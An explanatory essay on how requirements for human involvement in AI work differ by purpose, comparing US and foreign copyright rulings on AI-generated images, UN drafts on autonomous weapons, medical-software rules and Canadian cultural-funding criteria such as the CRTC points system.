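# Why standards for meaningful human involvement in AI work vary by purpose

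## What does a rule ask for when it requires a human to be involved?

A requirement for human involvement sets out what a person must do when an artificial intelligence (AI) system does part of the work. Such requirements exist in fields as different as copyright registration and warfare. Many are recent. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023), a study of how law already shapes people's part in automated decisions, cites a survey of more than forty policies on government algorithms alone. Other requirements are older than AI and apply to it even though they weren't written for it. For instance, only members of certain professions may write a medical prescription, so when software recommends a drug, a person must still prescribe it.

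Four bodies of rules show how far such requirements can differ.

- Copyright law in the United States protects works that have a human author. Where AI generated part of a work, protection covers only the expressive elements that a person supplied, meaning the wording, images and the like as opposed to the ideas behind them.
- Cultural funding rules direct money or official recognition to work that people make. Canada, for example, certifies a programme as Canadian partly by counting who fills its key creative positions, such as director or screenwriter.
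- Drafts of a United Nations text on autonomous weapons, which can identify, select and engage a target without an operator intervening in those tasks, call for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". The stated aim is compliance with international law, above all international humanitarian law (IHL), the law of armed conflict.
- Medical device regulators ask what a clinician can do with the advice that software gives. In the United States, some advisory software escapes device regulation if the clinician can review the basis of a recommendation independently.

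A person might type an instruction into an AI system, look at the result and approve it. If the result is a picture, she has probably not done enough to be its author under US copyright law. If she is a physician and the result is a treatment recommendation that shows her its grounds, asking, reading and approving may be all that the rules expect. Her behaviour is much the same in both cases, but the reason for requiring a person is different.

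### Contribution, control, oversight and responsibility

"Human involvement" covers at least four separate things, and a good deal of confusion comes from treating them as one.

Human contribution is what a person puts into the result. A novelist who writes a chapter and uses software to correct the spelling has contributed the chapter's wording. Someone who asks an AI system for a sad chapter about a lighthouse has contributed the idea but almost none of the wording.

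Human control is a person's power to determine, limit or stop what a system does. The *Rolling text* (2025), a working draft from the UN's group of governmental experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (GGE on LAWS), gives examples such as limits on the types of target, the duration and area of an operation, and the number of engagements, as well as a way to deactivate the weapon in time. A commander who sets such limits has some control over the weapon even while it selects individual targets on its own.

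Human oversight means watching a system operate while being able to understand it, judge it and intervene. A nurse who follows an automated infusion pump's readings, knows what they mean and can override a dose is overseeing the pump. A commander who sets limits before launch and then loses the radio link has exercised control but can no longer oversee the system.

Human responsibility concerns who must answer for the outcome. The weapons draft states that responsibility and accountability cannot pass to machines, so a state, a party to the conflict or an individual always carries them. Law can place responsibility on a person who had little of the other three. European law scholar Melanie Fink, whose research features in Leiden University's *Human in the loop*, describes civil servants who are formally accountable for AI-assisted decisions but lack the understanding or the time to influence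 them.

Any combination of these can be present without the rest. For example, a person who prompts a system for a picture can exercise a good deal of control by rejecting every version it produces, yet do none of the drawing.

### In the loop and on the loop

Engineers and lawyers often describe a person's position in relation to a "loop", the cycle in which a system takes in information, reaches a result and acts on it. With a human in the loop, a person must act before each output takes effect, such as by confirming a target or signing a clinical order. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person supervises and can step in. Humans are off the loop when nobody reviews the system's decisions or the process as a whole, as can happen when software rejects job applicants.

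The meaning of "human in the loop" is not settled. Crootof and colleagues define the term more broadly, as anyone involved in a single, particular decision made together with an algorithm, which includes some people whom others would call "on the loop." They don't require the person to be effective, because lawmakers so often create roles in which the person isn't. A clerk who approves everything is therefore still in the loop.

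Whether a human is involved also depends on how the task is defined. A lift without an operator is fully automated if the task is moving the car between floors, but if the task includes choosing the floor, the passenger makes most of the decisions. The European Union's data protection law restricts "solely automated" decisions with significant effects on people. Reuben Binns and Michael Veale, whom Crootof and colleagues discuss, point out that this test applies only to the last step. An automated score may largely determine the outcome before an official sees the case, yet the official's involvement can take the decision outside the restriction. In weapons policy, a definition that covers only the selection and attack of targets leaves out the people who build and use software that recommends targets.

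"In the loop" describes only a person's position in a process, not what she knows, what she can change or why she is there.

### Nine reasons for having a person there

Crootof and colleagues sort the possible reasons for involving a human into nine roles. They offer the list as illustrative, and one person may fill several roles at once.

| Role | Why the person is there | Example |
|---|---|---|
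| Corrective | To put right outputs that are wrong, biased or unsuited to the case | A physician adjusts a risk estimate that assumes transfusions, because the patient refuses them |
| Resilience | To take over or shut the system down when it fails | A pilot takes the controls when the autopilot sends the plane into a dive |
| Justificatory | To give reasons for a decision | A judge explains the length of a sentence |
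| Dignitary | To treat the person affected as a person, not as data | An official hears a case that software could have decided alone |
| Accountability | To answer for the outcome | A physician keeps the final decision when software only advises |
| Stand-in | To show that somebody has done something about automation | An employee ticks a box for each output |
| Friction | To slow a process down | A trader must approve each trade that a high-speed algorithm proposes |
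| "Warm body" | To keep a human job in existence | A driver stays in the cab of an automated truck |
| Interface | To connect the system with its users | A tax adviser enters a client's details and explains the result |

The human's most familiar role is to correct errors, and a notorious failure at Michigan's unemployment agency shows the need for it. The agency's MIDAS system flagged people for fraud, sent questionnaires to mailboxes that many of them no longer checked and, when they did not reply, began to seize their tax refunds and wages, all without human involvement. A later audit found that 93 per cent of these automated fraud findings were wrong, as were 44 per cent of the findings that a human had reviewed. The two sets of cases may have differed, so the figures do not isolate the effect of review, but they suggest that adding a reviewer is not enough. After a lawsuit, the state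 committed to involving a person in every fraud determination.

Other roles have little to do with accuracy. A prisoner refused parole needs reasons in order to accept or contest the refusal, and some systems cannot give any. Crootof and colleagues cite an experiment by Kirsten Martin and Ari Waldman in which people judged a legal decision less legitimate as AI's part in it grew, although the source of the data affected their judgments far more. Some arguments for involving a human appeal to dignity. The strong version holds that it is objectifying for a machine to make an important decision about someone, and that a human decision-maker solves this simply by being human. The weaker version holds that a person helps because she can listen, consider circumstances and hear a challenge, which makes dignity depend on the other roles.

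A physician with the information, time and authority to reject a recommendation can reasonably be held accountable for accepting it. Someone who takes the blame without having had any real influence is accountable in name only. M.C. Elish and Tim Hwang call such a person a "liability sponge."

What the person needs depends on her role. To correct errors, she must be able to change the result. Someone who justifies decisions needs to understand how the machine reached them, but doesn't need the power to change them. A "liability sponge", who is there to absorb legal responsibility, needs only to be present. If a rule requires "human review" without saying why, the system's designer has to guess which role the reviewer should fill.

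None of the nine roles in the catalogue is that of an author, a gap that matters when comparing the four standards. Crootof and colleagues were studying decisions, where the person checks, explains or answers for something. Copyright requires a person who created the work itself. Cultural funding fits the list better, because a funder that wants to keep screenwriters in work has a "warm body" aim, but the funder may equally care about whose imagination shaped the film.

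### The warning against simply adding a person

Regulators often respond to a machine's flaws by requiring a human to be involved. Crootof and colleagues call this the "MABA-MABA trap", after lists of what "men are better at" and what "machines are better at". The approach is appealing because software copes badly with unusual cases and people cope better, so a system with both should have the strengths of each.

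It fails because pairing a person with a machine changes the person's work. Someone who used to perform a task now watches a machine perform it, and people are poor at sustained watching. Their own skills fade. They also tend to accept the machine's output without enough independent checking, which is known as automation bias, and every handover between machine and person is another chance for error. US road safety investigators found sixteen crashes in which Tesla's Autopilot stopped controlling the car less than one second before impact, leaving a human formally in charge but with no time to react.

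The partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979 is a more complicated example of the same thing. Staff took actions that uncovered the reactor core, but this was not simply human error, because their instruments showed an open valve as closed and none showed whether water covered the core. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) similarly concludes that, with AI, much depends on the technical set-up and failures often lie outside the person's control.

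Crootof and colleagues want lawmakers to specify the human's role and then regulate the whole system around it. US railway rules do this by requiring designers of automatic train control to give operators adequate warning before they must act, and timely feedback on what the system is doing and why. Crootof and colleagues do not argue for removing people, and they take no common position on which decisions belong to humans.

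The warning applies most strongly to rules that require a person because the machine may be wrong. If diagnostic software never made a mistake, for example, one of the main reasons for having a clinician check it would disappear. The warning applies much less to copyright, because eliminating an image generator's mistakes would not help settle who authored the picture.

### Six questions for any standard

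Standards as different as these become comparable once each has to answer the same questions.

1. What is it for? The purpose may be a good to secure, such as human creative work, or a harm to prevent, such as an unlawful attack.
2. What must the person determine? It might be the words on a page, the class of permissible targets or the treatment of one patient.
3. When must the person act? A commander may set limits hours before a weapon fires, while a clinician's judgement falls between the recommendation and the treatment.
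4. With what knowledge and power? A reviewer who cannot understand an output, or cannot reject it, satisfies some rules and defeats the point of others.
5. How does anyone prove it? Drafts and editing records can show what an author did. For a weapon or a medical product the evidence is more likely to lie in design documents, testing and training.
6. What follows from failure? An artist may find that nobody owns the picture, and a producer may lose funding. A software company may face the regulation it hoped to avoid, and an unlawful attack may cost lives and lead to prosecution.

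### Differences in legal force

The standards bind in different ways. Copyright's requirement rests on a statute and the courts' reading of it. In the United States, a statute also sets the terms on which clinical decision support software, which gives health professionals information or recommendations about a patient's care, falls outside device regulation, but much of the working detail comes from Food and Drug Administration (FDA) guidance. Such guidance lacks the force of statute, but Crootof and colleagues observe that in practice the people it concerns treat it as authoritative or close to binding. A grant condition binds only those who take the money.

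The weapons standard has the weakest legal form. The December 2025 draft begins by stating that no part of it has consensus until the whole text does, and it leaves open what kind of instrument might follow. A United Nations transcript records that the expert group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, still without settling the kind of instrument. Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) describes the report as "significantly watered down". In November, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), states agreed only to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, without committing to binding rules.

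States also disagree about what the words would require if adopted. In another United Nations transcript, Türkiye stated its understanding that the references to control and human judgement create no legal standards beyond existing IHL and do not require constant direct control of a weapon. Whether or not states adopt the draft, existing IHL requires a commander who uses an autonomous weapon to distinguish civilians from combatants, weigh expected civilian harm against military advantage and take precautions in attack.

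## How much must a person contribute before copyright protects the work?

Copyright gives an author exclusive rights, for a limited time, to copy and distribute a work. In the United States, the Constitution lets Congress promote progress by securing such rights to "authors". These rights reward people for creating things, and software needs no reward. The fullest official account of what this means for AI is the U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence Part 2* (2025), which draws on more than 10,000 public comments. The Office, which registers copyright claims, fears that if quickly made AI output displaces human work in the market, extra legal protection for that output would undermine the goals of copyright. Shira Perlmutter, the head of the Office, said in its *Copyright Office Releases Part 2 of Artificial Intelligence Report* (2025) that the Office's conclusions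 "turn on the centrality of human creativity to copyright".

The rule also helps to identify who made what. Copyright arises automatically when an author fixes an original work in some lasting form, but owners of US works generally must register them before suing. If a work contains more than a trivial amount of AI-generated material, the applicant must disclose it and briefly describe the human author's part. If no person contributed enough, anyone may copy the result.

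The quality of a picture doesn't matter under a rule with this purpose. Neither does who held the title of illustrator, though a cultural funder might take that into account.

### From the camera to the telephone directory

In 1884 the Supreme Court had to decide whether a photograph could have an author. The Burrow-Giles Lithographic Company had copied Napoleon Sarony's photograph of Oscar Wilde and argued that the picture was the product of a machine. The Court defined an author as the person "to whom anything owes its origin" and found that Sarony had posed Wilde, chosen and arranged the costume and draperies, arranged the light and shade, and drawn out the expression he wanted. Those contributions were enough to make him the author, even though he used a camera.

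Neil Gorsuch, then an appeals court judge, explained in *Meshwerks v. Toyota* (2008) that copyright covers a photograph to the extent that it reflects the photographer's decisions about such things as pose, background and lighting. Sarony's victory therefore did not give photographers a claim to everything in front of the lens, such as a sitter's face.

*Feist v. Rural* (1991) concerned a telephone directory whose publisher had put work into compiling the listings. The Supreme Court held that work alone, or "sweat of the brow", does not earn copyright. The material must be original, meaning that the author created it independently and with at least a little creativity. Most works easily meet this very low standard. But copyright protects only the parts of a work that are original to the person claiming it, and this limit causes most of the trouble for people who use AI.

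### Why prompts alone fall short

According to the U.S. Copyright Office, a work doesn't lose protection because a person used AI to help make it. A film studio can use AI to make an actor look younger, and a songwriter can ask it for ideas and then write her own song. Protection becomes uncertain when the system makes expressive choices itself. Whether it does depends on how the person uses it, so a program that only assists the artist in one project may make the artist's choices in another.

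A prompt is an instruction to an AI system, usually in words. Copyright does not cover ideas, so the author is the person who turns an idea into a fixed expression. The Supreme Court held this in *Community for Creative Non-Violence v. Reid* (1989), a dispute over a commissioned sculpture. An appeals court in the same litigation found that the charity that conceived the sculpture could not become an author just by commissioning it and giving detailed directions.

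A person can sometimes be the author even when someone else physically produces the work. In *Andrien v. Southern Ocean County Chamber of Commerce* (1991), a man had a printer rescale and print a collection of maps, and he directed the job in such detail that only simple transcription remained. He was the author, but the court added that this holds only if the other party's work is "rote or mechanical."

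The question for AI is therefore whether the system merely transcribes what the user has already expressed. The Office concluded that it does not, and gave an example using Gemini, Google's chatbot. The Office prompted Gemini for a professional photograph of a bespectacled cat in a robe, reading the Sunday newspaper and smoking a pipe in foggy weather, and added terms about lens, lighting, focus and composition. The image included the cat, the glasses and the pipe, but not the highly detailed wood that the prompt requested. Gemini also determined whatever the prompt left unspecified, including the cat's breed, colouring, pose and expression, and added a human hand holding the newspaper.

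The Office then entered the same prompt again and received a very different picture. If the prompt had determined the expression, it should have produced roughly the same picture both times. The company behind Udio, a music generator, similarly tells users that one text describes an infinite number of possible tracks.

The repeat test is good evidence, but it cannot be the whole standard. Some image generators let the user set a "seed", a number that starts the process, and then return nearly identical pictures for the same prompt. A user who fixed the seed would get the same cat every time but still would not have chosen its breed. The Office in effect accepts this point, since it treats human control as decisive rather than the predictability of the outcome.

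Repeated prompting does not strengthen a copyright claim either. Time and effort are irrelevant under *Feist*, and the Office sees no material difference between how revised prompts and first prompts work. Each attempt gives the user more pictures to choose from, but no more control over how the system makes them. The Office does not consider choosing the best one authorship, and agreed with the Kernochan Center, a research centre at Columbia Law School, that picking a single output "is not itself a creative act".

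The Office based all of this on a finding about "current generally available technology" as of January 2025. It did not hold that prompts can never amount to authorship.

### Three routes to protection

A person who uses AI can still hold copyright in part of the result, sometimes a large part. The Copyright Office recognises three ways to qualify, and one work can combine them.

#### Human work that remains visible

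The artist Kris Kashtanova drew a mask-like face with stems, rosebuds and leaves by hand, then gave the drawing to an AI system with a short prompt for a photorealistic young cyborg woman with flowers coming out of her head. The resulting image, *Rose Enigma*, is realistic and three-dimensional, but the drawing's mask outline, placement of features and arrangement of flowers are still recognisable in it. Kashtanova's copyright application excluded what the system had added, such as the lifelike rendering of the nose and lips and the shadows in the background. The U.S. Copyright Office registered the work in 2023, but only for the human drawing "clearly perceptible" in it.

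The Copyright Office refused to register Ankit Sahni's image *Suryast*. He had used an AI application to render his photograph of a sunset over a building in the style of Van Gogh's *The Starry Night*. The Office's review board concluded that he had too little creative control over the output and that the output did not clearly show his original photograph. Sahni sued in May 2026. According to IP & Media Law Updates' *Copyrighting AI and Art* (2026), his facts may be stronger than those of other challengers, because he started from his own picture and it is hard to say which parts of the image he should disclaim.

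The two cases are hard to distinguish because both artists supplied a picture of their own and got it back transformed. The difference depends on how much of the original survives, and reasonable people could disagree about that when looking at the same image. Choosing Van Gogh's style probably adds little to Sahni's claim, since a style is closer to an idea than to an expression, but he was certainly the author of his photograph.

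#### Selection and arrangement

Kashtanova had earlier made a comic book, *Zarya of the Dawn*, with images generated by Midjourney. The Office protected the text, which Kashtanova wrote, and the selection and arrangement of the words and images, but not the individual images. Reprinting the comic would therefore infringe, but copying one unedited image without the words probably would not.

The Copyright Office generally refuses to register a compilation of only two or three elements, because selecting so few involves too little creativity. A single AI-generated picture with a caption is therefore unlikely to qualify as a compilation, although the caption might have its own copyright if it contains enough original wording.

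#### Modification

A person can also contribute by changing what the system produced. If someone repaints part of an image by hand, for example, copyright covers the changes but not the generated image.

Edits made with an AI system's own tools can also count toward copyright protection. Midjourney, for example, lets users select a region of a picture and generate new content only there. Its demonstration replaces a trail through a meadow with a stream. Although the user still types prompts, the Office observes that such tools, unlike prompts alone, can let her control the selection and placement of individual elements. Whether she has contributed enough for protection depends on the case.

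None of these routes extends copyright to the AI-generated material itself. A film with AI-generated backgrounds, for instance, has copyright as a film even if the backgrounds alone have none. Despite this limit, the Office had registered hundreds of works containing AI-generated material by January 2025, and a year later it reported thousands of registrations for works created using AI.

### What the American courts have decided

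The computer scientist Stephen Thaler applied to register copyright in a picture, *A Recent Entrance to Paradise*. He named his AI system, the "Creativity Machine", as its author and claimed no human contribution. The Copyright Office refused, and a federal district court upheld the refusal in 2023.

The Court of Appeals for the District of Columbia Circuit agreed in March 2025, based on the statute's wording. Copyright generally lasts for the author's life plus seventy years. Some rights pass to the author's widow, widower or children, and an application must give the author's nationality or domicile. These provisions make sense only if authors are human beings.

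Thaler then asked the Supreme Court whether a work can have copyright without "a direct, traditional authorial contribution by a natural person" (petition quoted in the Artificial Inventor Project's *Thaler v Perlmutter*). The Court declined to hear the case on 2 March 2026. *Supreme Court denies artificial intelligence authorship claim for artwork copyright* (Bomboy, 2026) reports that it did so without comment. The refusal leaves the appeals court's ruling in place but does not endorse its reasoning. Because Thaler had disclaimed any role, that ruling leaves open how much a person must do when she uses AI as a tool.

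*Allen v. Perlmutter* raises this question. Jason Allen used Midjourney to make *Théâtre D'opéra Spatial*, which won an art competition at a state fair. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Defendants' Response to Plaintiff's Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives the government's account of his process. Allen entered prompts at least 624 times, and each time Midjourney returned four candidate images. He picked one, asked for variations and accepted one of those. He then retouched the picture in Photoshop and enlarged it with other software. He never gave the Office his prompts, and compared disclosing them to explaining a magic trick.

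The Office was willing to consider registering Allen's own edits if he disclaimed the Midjourney image, but he declined, so the dispute is about whether he can claim the whole picture. Allen argues that the Office applies a double standard, because photographers get copyright even when chance plays a part in what their cameras capture. The government replies that photographers don't own every element of their pictures either, and that Allen's descriptions of subject, tone, colour and composition were ideas that Midjourney turned into expression.

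Both sides had fully briefed their motions by May 2026, when IP & Media Law Updates expected the ruling to be the first to directly address how much creative direction is enough. Even a win for Allen might not fully settle that question, because he sued under the statute that governs challenges to federal agencies, so the court must decide whether the refusal was arbitrary or contrary to law. The government argues that if he wins, the court should have the Office reconsider the application rather than order it to register the work.

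### China, the European Union and the United Kingdom

The Beijing Internet Court took a far more generous view of prompting in November 2023. A man surnamed Li had made an image with Stable Diffusion, an image generator, and sued someone who used the image without permission. The court accepted that an author must be human and found that Li was the image's author. According to the U.S. Copyright Office's summary of the judgment, the court reasoned that his selection of over 150 prompts and his later adjustments showed "intellectual achievements" and personal expression. The ruling does not bind other Chinese courts.

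A court in Zhangjiagang, in Jiangsu province, reached the opposite result in a ruling that became public in 2025. A designer had used Midjourney to make pictures of children's chairs shaped like butterflies, and sued over similar chairs that a company was selling. She could not recreate the pictures for the court or produce original records of how she had made them, and the judges found that she had not shown an original contribution.

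The Chinese cases can be reconciled because the judges in both asked whether the user's own choices had shaped the image, and only one of the two users could prove it. The sharper conflict is with the United States. Li's rounds of prompting and adjustment counted as evidence of authorship in Beijing, while the Office gives no weight to the number of times Allen revised his prompts. Japan's official guidelines also allow prompting more weight than the Office does. They list as relevant factors the amount and content of the user's instructions, the number of attempts, the selection among outputs and any later changes by hand.

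In the European Union, a work must be the author's own intellectual creation. The usual test is whether the author expressed her personality through free and creative choices. The Court of Justice applied this test to a portrait photograph in *Painer* (2011). A photographer can choose the background, pose and lighting beforehand, the framing and angle when taking the picture, and the developing technique afterwards. In *Football Dataco* (2012), a case about football fixture lists, the same court held that labour and skill do not justify protection unless they express originality, a position close to that in *Feist*.

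Prompt writers clearly make free choices, but it is harder to decide whether those choices appear in the picture or only in the request for it. The European test therefore raises the same problem that arises in American law. When EU governments answered a questionnaire in 2024, most thought existing copyright principles were adequate. They agreed that AI-generated content qualifies for copyright only if the human input in the creative process was "significant", and that a purely AI-generated work cannot qualify.

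The United Kingdom is an exception because its Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988 protects a work "generated by computer in circumstances such that there is no human author". The Act treats the person who made the arrangements necessary for creating the work as its author, and protection lasts fifty years from when the work was made. Hong Kong and New Zealand have similar provisions.

The British rule makes sense as a reward for organising the production of useful material, but much less sense as a reward for human expression, because it applies only where there is none. It's also unclear who benefits. The user who typed the prompt and the company that built the system could both claim to have made the necessary arrangements, and the UK Intellectual Property Office found no case law that applied the provision to AI. After a consultation that began in 2021, the government kept the rule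 because it could not tell whether removing it would help or harm innovation. In December 2024 it opened another consultation that again covered computer-generated works. Removing the protection would require legislation.

### Is detailed prompting a form of authorship?

The law professors Pamela Samuelson, Christopher Jon Sprigman and Matthew Sag told the U.S. Copyright Office that a person should count as a work's author if she instructs an AI system in enough detail that the output reflects her original conception of the work. Christa Laser, another legal scholar, wrote that detailed prompts give users remarkable control over lighting, pose, style, expression and setting. These closely resemble the choices that won the photographer Napoleon Sarony his 1884 Supreme Court case.

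Law360's *Allen v. Perlmutter* notes that Allen, too, likens his use of AI to the use of a camera. The comparison has some force, since photographers do not draw anything and copyright law accepts a good deal of accident in other arts. A wildlife photographer who leaves a camera running in a forest does not decide which animal walks past, and Jackson Pollock could not determine where every drop of paint would land.

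The Office answers that these artists still determine most of what we see. Pollock chose his colours, the number of layers and the placement of each addition, and he carried out those choices himself. Copyright in the wildlife picture rests mainly on the angle, location and exposure that the photographer set. Sarony arranged the physical draperies in front of the camera. By contrast, when a user asks for "soft light", the system determines where the light falls.

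A different argument holds that the user becomes an author by accepting the AI's output. It goes back to *Alfred Bell v. Catalda* (1951), a case about engravings of old paintings, in which the court suggested that if a clap of thunder made an engraver's hand slip, he could adopt the accidental variation as his own. The Evangelical Christian Publishers Association compared repeated prompting to a painter dabbing at a canvas until the picture matches her vision.

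But the engraver made the slip with his own hand, and the painter makes each dab. Jane Ginsburg and Luke Ali Budiardjo, who write about machines and authorship, object that letting people become authors by adopting works they did nothing to execute would give them rights in ideas. The law professor Daniel Gervais imagines walking into a gallery to look for a painting of an elephant at sunset, with trees in the distance. Even if he finds one that fits his idea exactly, he is not its author. Any defender of adoption would find it hard to explain why the answer should be different when a machine made the picture.

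The argument that a detailed prompt can be enough for copyright is harder to dismiss, because the reply depends on how closely today's systems follow instructions. The Authors Guild and Gervais, both sceptics, accept that an exceptionally detailed prompt might be enough, though they expect such cases to be rare.

One compromise would treat the user like a photographer and protect only the elements that she specified and that appear in the picture. This would avoid giving her copyright in the whole image because of one good paragraph. But she might not gain much. "A woman in a red dress stands to the left of a tall window" is still an idea that any painter may use, and many different pictures could fit even a page of such sentences. Her claim would also be hard to assess without the prompts, which is one reason Allen's refusal to disclose his did not help his case.

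### What more controllable models would change

The U.S. Copyright Office accepts that AI systems could someday give users so much control that the machine's part becomes rote or mechanical. The user could then count as the author, like the man with the maps. The Office adds that greater automation could instead reduce users' control. Some systems already rewrite a user's prompt before acting on it, which adds more machine choices between the user's words and the picture.

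Newer models, released from early 2025, already let people edit an image step by step in plain English, but the U.S. Copyright Office sets them aside in its filing against Allen. Allen's record did not indicate that his first 623 prompts influenced how Midjourney processed the 624th. He could only accept or reject each image as a whole.

Suppose instead that an illustrator generates a room and then gives forty instructions to change it, such as moving the lamp to the desk, turning the woman towards the door and removing a chair. Each time, the model keeps everything else as it was. The comparison with rolling dice no longer fits, because every step builds on the last. Her work looks more like the region-by-region editing that the Office already accepts as a possible basis for protection. She would have a reasonable claim to the arrangement she built, if it is creative enough, but not to the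 grain of the desk or the woman's face if she left them as the model drew them.

However, a better model does not automatically strengthen the user's copyright claim. A model that faithfully follows forty instructions can also produce a finished, attractive picture of a room from four words, and most people will probably use it that way. Someone who types four words contributes no more than she would with a worse model. Her picture might look as accomplished as the illustrator's, so a saved editing history would help distinguish their contributions.

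## What human role do cultural funders require?

Governments use grants, tax credits and broadcasting rules partly to help artists earn a living. These measures also help people tell their own country's stories, which is hardest where a larger neighbour or a majority language dominates film and television. The money often comes from taxpayers or lottery players, so the bodies that distribute it have to spend it fairly, preferably on work that the market would not have paid for.

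Because of these aims, funders consider who makes a work as well as the work itself. Suppose that a Canadian crew of eighty shoots a film, and a producer working alone uses AI to generate one that audiences cannot tell apart from it. Only the first production paid eighty people and gave the younger ones experience for their next job. Copyright in each film would depend on whether it contains a person's expression, but a funder would also consider who was employed to make it.

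### How Canada counts its creators

In November 2025, Canada's broadcasting regulator, the Canadian Radio-television and Telecommunications Commission (CRTC), redefined a "Canadian program" in Broadcasting Regulatory Policy 2025-299 (CRTC, 2025), after receiving 480 written submissions and hearing 78 parties. Under this policy, the CRTC certifies programmes but does not award grants. Broadcasters can count certified programmes towards their obligations to spend money on Canadian content or to show it.

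The CRTC wants Canadian stories told from a Canadian perspective. To support creativity, employment and skills development across the industry, it also requires Canadians in important jobs.

A live-action production can earn up to fourteen points for jobs that Canadians fill. The director, the screenwriter and the showrunner, who has overall creative charge of a series, are worth two points each. The two lead performers, director of photography, production designer, picture editor, composer and effects director are worth one point each. The heads of costume, make-up and hair share a single point.

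A production normally needs at least 60 per cent of the available points, excluding those for any job it does not use. Either the director or the screenwriter must also be Canadian, and another Canadian must play one of the two leads. If Canadians own half the copyright or less, the threshold rises to 80 per cent and both the director and the screenwriter must be Canadian. Canadians must always own at least 20 per cent of the copyright.

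On-screen content counts for much less. A drama set entirely in Canada with Canadian lead characters earns one bonus point, half as much as it would for having a Canadian director.

### The rule on AI

In a few sentences on AI, the CRTC ruled that key creative positions and functions "should be filled and performed by humans". AI may help them, but humans should hold creative control. According to law firm McCarthy Tétrault's *CRTC Signals Human-First Approach to AI in Canadian Content Certification* (2026), a role that AI fills earns no points, but the production can still qualify if people in other roles earn enough.

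The CRTC's reason for wanting humans to have "creative control" is largely economic. It says they should have control to "support economic opportunities and remuneration" for Canadian creators. That helps to explain some of the jobs on its list. In animation, for example, one point goes to in-betweening, which means drawing the frames between an animator's main poses. An in-betweener may add little that copyright would protect, but the point makes sense as support for a job.

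Unifor, a trade union, asked the CRTC for clear boundaries to protect jobs. The Independent Broadcast Group argued that AI-generated material should make no difference as long as the people using the tools are Canadian, and the broadcaster Channel Zero warned against rigid rules. The CRTC concluded that the record contained no clear policy proposals on AI. It set no limit on how much AI a production may use, and it did not define creative control.

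McCarthy Tétrault asks how much a person can rely on AI before losing that control, and whether a Canadian AI system trained on Canadian content deserves different treatment. The purpose of the rule suggests that a system's nationality should not earn points, because a model built in Montreal is not paid a director's fee and its engineers hold none of the positions on the list.

The ruling does not necessarily cover every programme that counts as Canadian, because the CRTC also recognises productions that the federal tax-credit office has certified under its own criteria. Its legal force also depends on regulations that the CRTC (2026) proposed in February. These were to take effect on 1 September 2026, or on registration if later, with the older criteria applying until then. Karadeglija (2026), in *CRTC to go ahead with implementing Cancon streaming rules U.S. opposes*, reported that wider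 efforts to regulate Canadian content on streaming services had played a role in ending trade talks with the United States. In mid-September the CRTC was still waiting for details of the government's shifting approach, according to Legree (2026), in *CRTC commissioner promises support for local programming as regulator awaits federal directive*.

### A director who uses AI heavily

A Canadian director might use AI to draft her storyboards, generate her crowd scenes and propose several cuts of every sequence. She would still write the instructions, reject most of the output, rehearse the actors and decide on the final version. She would hold the post and, on any ordinary understanding, have creative control, so the production should receive its two points for her, however much of the footage AI generated.

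The music is harder to classify. Suppose the film has the same jobs as one of the CRTC's worked examples: a director, a screenwriter, two leads, a director of photography, an editor and a composer, worth nine points in all. Canadians direct, write and play the first lead, which earns five points. Foreigners do the rest, except that the director generates the score with AI instead of hiring a composer. The result depends on how the CRTC classifies her work on the score.

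| Treatment of the composer's job | Score | Result at the 60 per cent threshold |
|---|---|---|
| AI filled the job | 5 out of 9 (55.6%) | Fails |
| The film had no composer | 5 out of 8 (62.5%) | Passes |
| The director was the composer | 6 out of 9 (66.7%) | Passes |

An AI-generated soundtrack could be treated in three ways: the director counts as the composer, the composer's job counts as unused, or the job counts as filled by AI. The first looks doubtful, because the CRTC awards the composer point only when a production has commissioned a Canadian to compose original music for it. The ruling on AI does not settle which of the other two applies. If the job counted as unused, a film that failed with a foreign composer could pass by replacing the composer with software, which would be odd. Treating the job as filled by AI fits the policy's purpose better.

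Now suppose the director types one sentence for each scene and always accepts the first version. Her title and credit stay the same. Most people would say she has little creative control, although nobody else on the production has more. The CRTC has not explained how it would distinguish her from the director who rejected most of the versions she saw.

She might instead fail the CRTC's requirement that Canadians own at least a fifth of the copyright. If she contributed too little for the images to have copyright, there may not be much for a Canadian to own. But how copyright applies to AI-generated material remains unsettled, as an industry association told the CRTC during the consultation.

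### Three things that funders regulate

Cultural funders have to decide how AI may be used in the work they fund, in writing applications and in assessing them. A funder can be strict about one of these and relaxed about another.

Telefilm Canada, the federal film funder, set out its position in *Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence in Projects* (2025). In Britain, the British Film Institute (BFI) funds film with National Lottery money, while Arts Council England supports the arts more widely. Creative Industries Fund NL, a Dutch fund for design, architecture and digital culture, has had its *Guidelines on the Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence (GAI)* in force since February 2026. Artadia is an American non-profit that gives awards to artists. Leitrim County Council (2026) runs an arts office in rural Ireland.

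| Funder | The funded work | Writing the application | Assessing the application |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telefilm Canada | People in key creative roles; no projects made primarily by AI | AI allowed, with disclosure | Not covered |
| BFI | AI allowed, with disclosure | AI allowed, with disclosure | People assess creative content |
| Arts Council England | Ordinary funding criteria | AI allowed, "cautiously" | Staff assess and decide |
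| Creative Industries Fund NL | Not covered | AI allowed, with disclosure | No generative AI |
| Artadia | AI may not create the primary content | Disclosure if AI was a primary contributor | Human jurors only |
| Leitrim County Council | Not covered | No substantial drafting by AI | No generative AI in judging merit |

### The funded work

Telefilm Canada rejects projects in which AI "substantially dominates or replaces the creative process" to the point of being their main creator. It also requires people in key roles to "exercise sufficient talent and judgment to be recognized as the author of their contribution", so holding the role is not enough. A director who accepted the AI's first version every time would struggle to meet this test. A director who used AI for storyboards and crowd scenes would have much less trouble, because Telefilm expressly accepts AI tools for storyboards, special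 effects and animating characters.

Manitoba Film & Music, a provincial funder, goes further and borrows directly from copyright. Under its *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, a project with AI-assisted elements may be eligible if the applicant can show substantive human authorship and control, and that the work is "fully copyrightable under Canadian law". Read literally, "fully" is demanding, and it isn't clear whether a film with unprotected AI-generated backgrounds would qualify.

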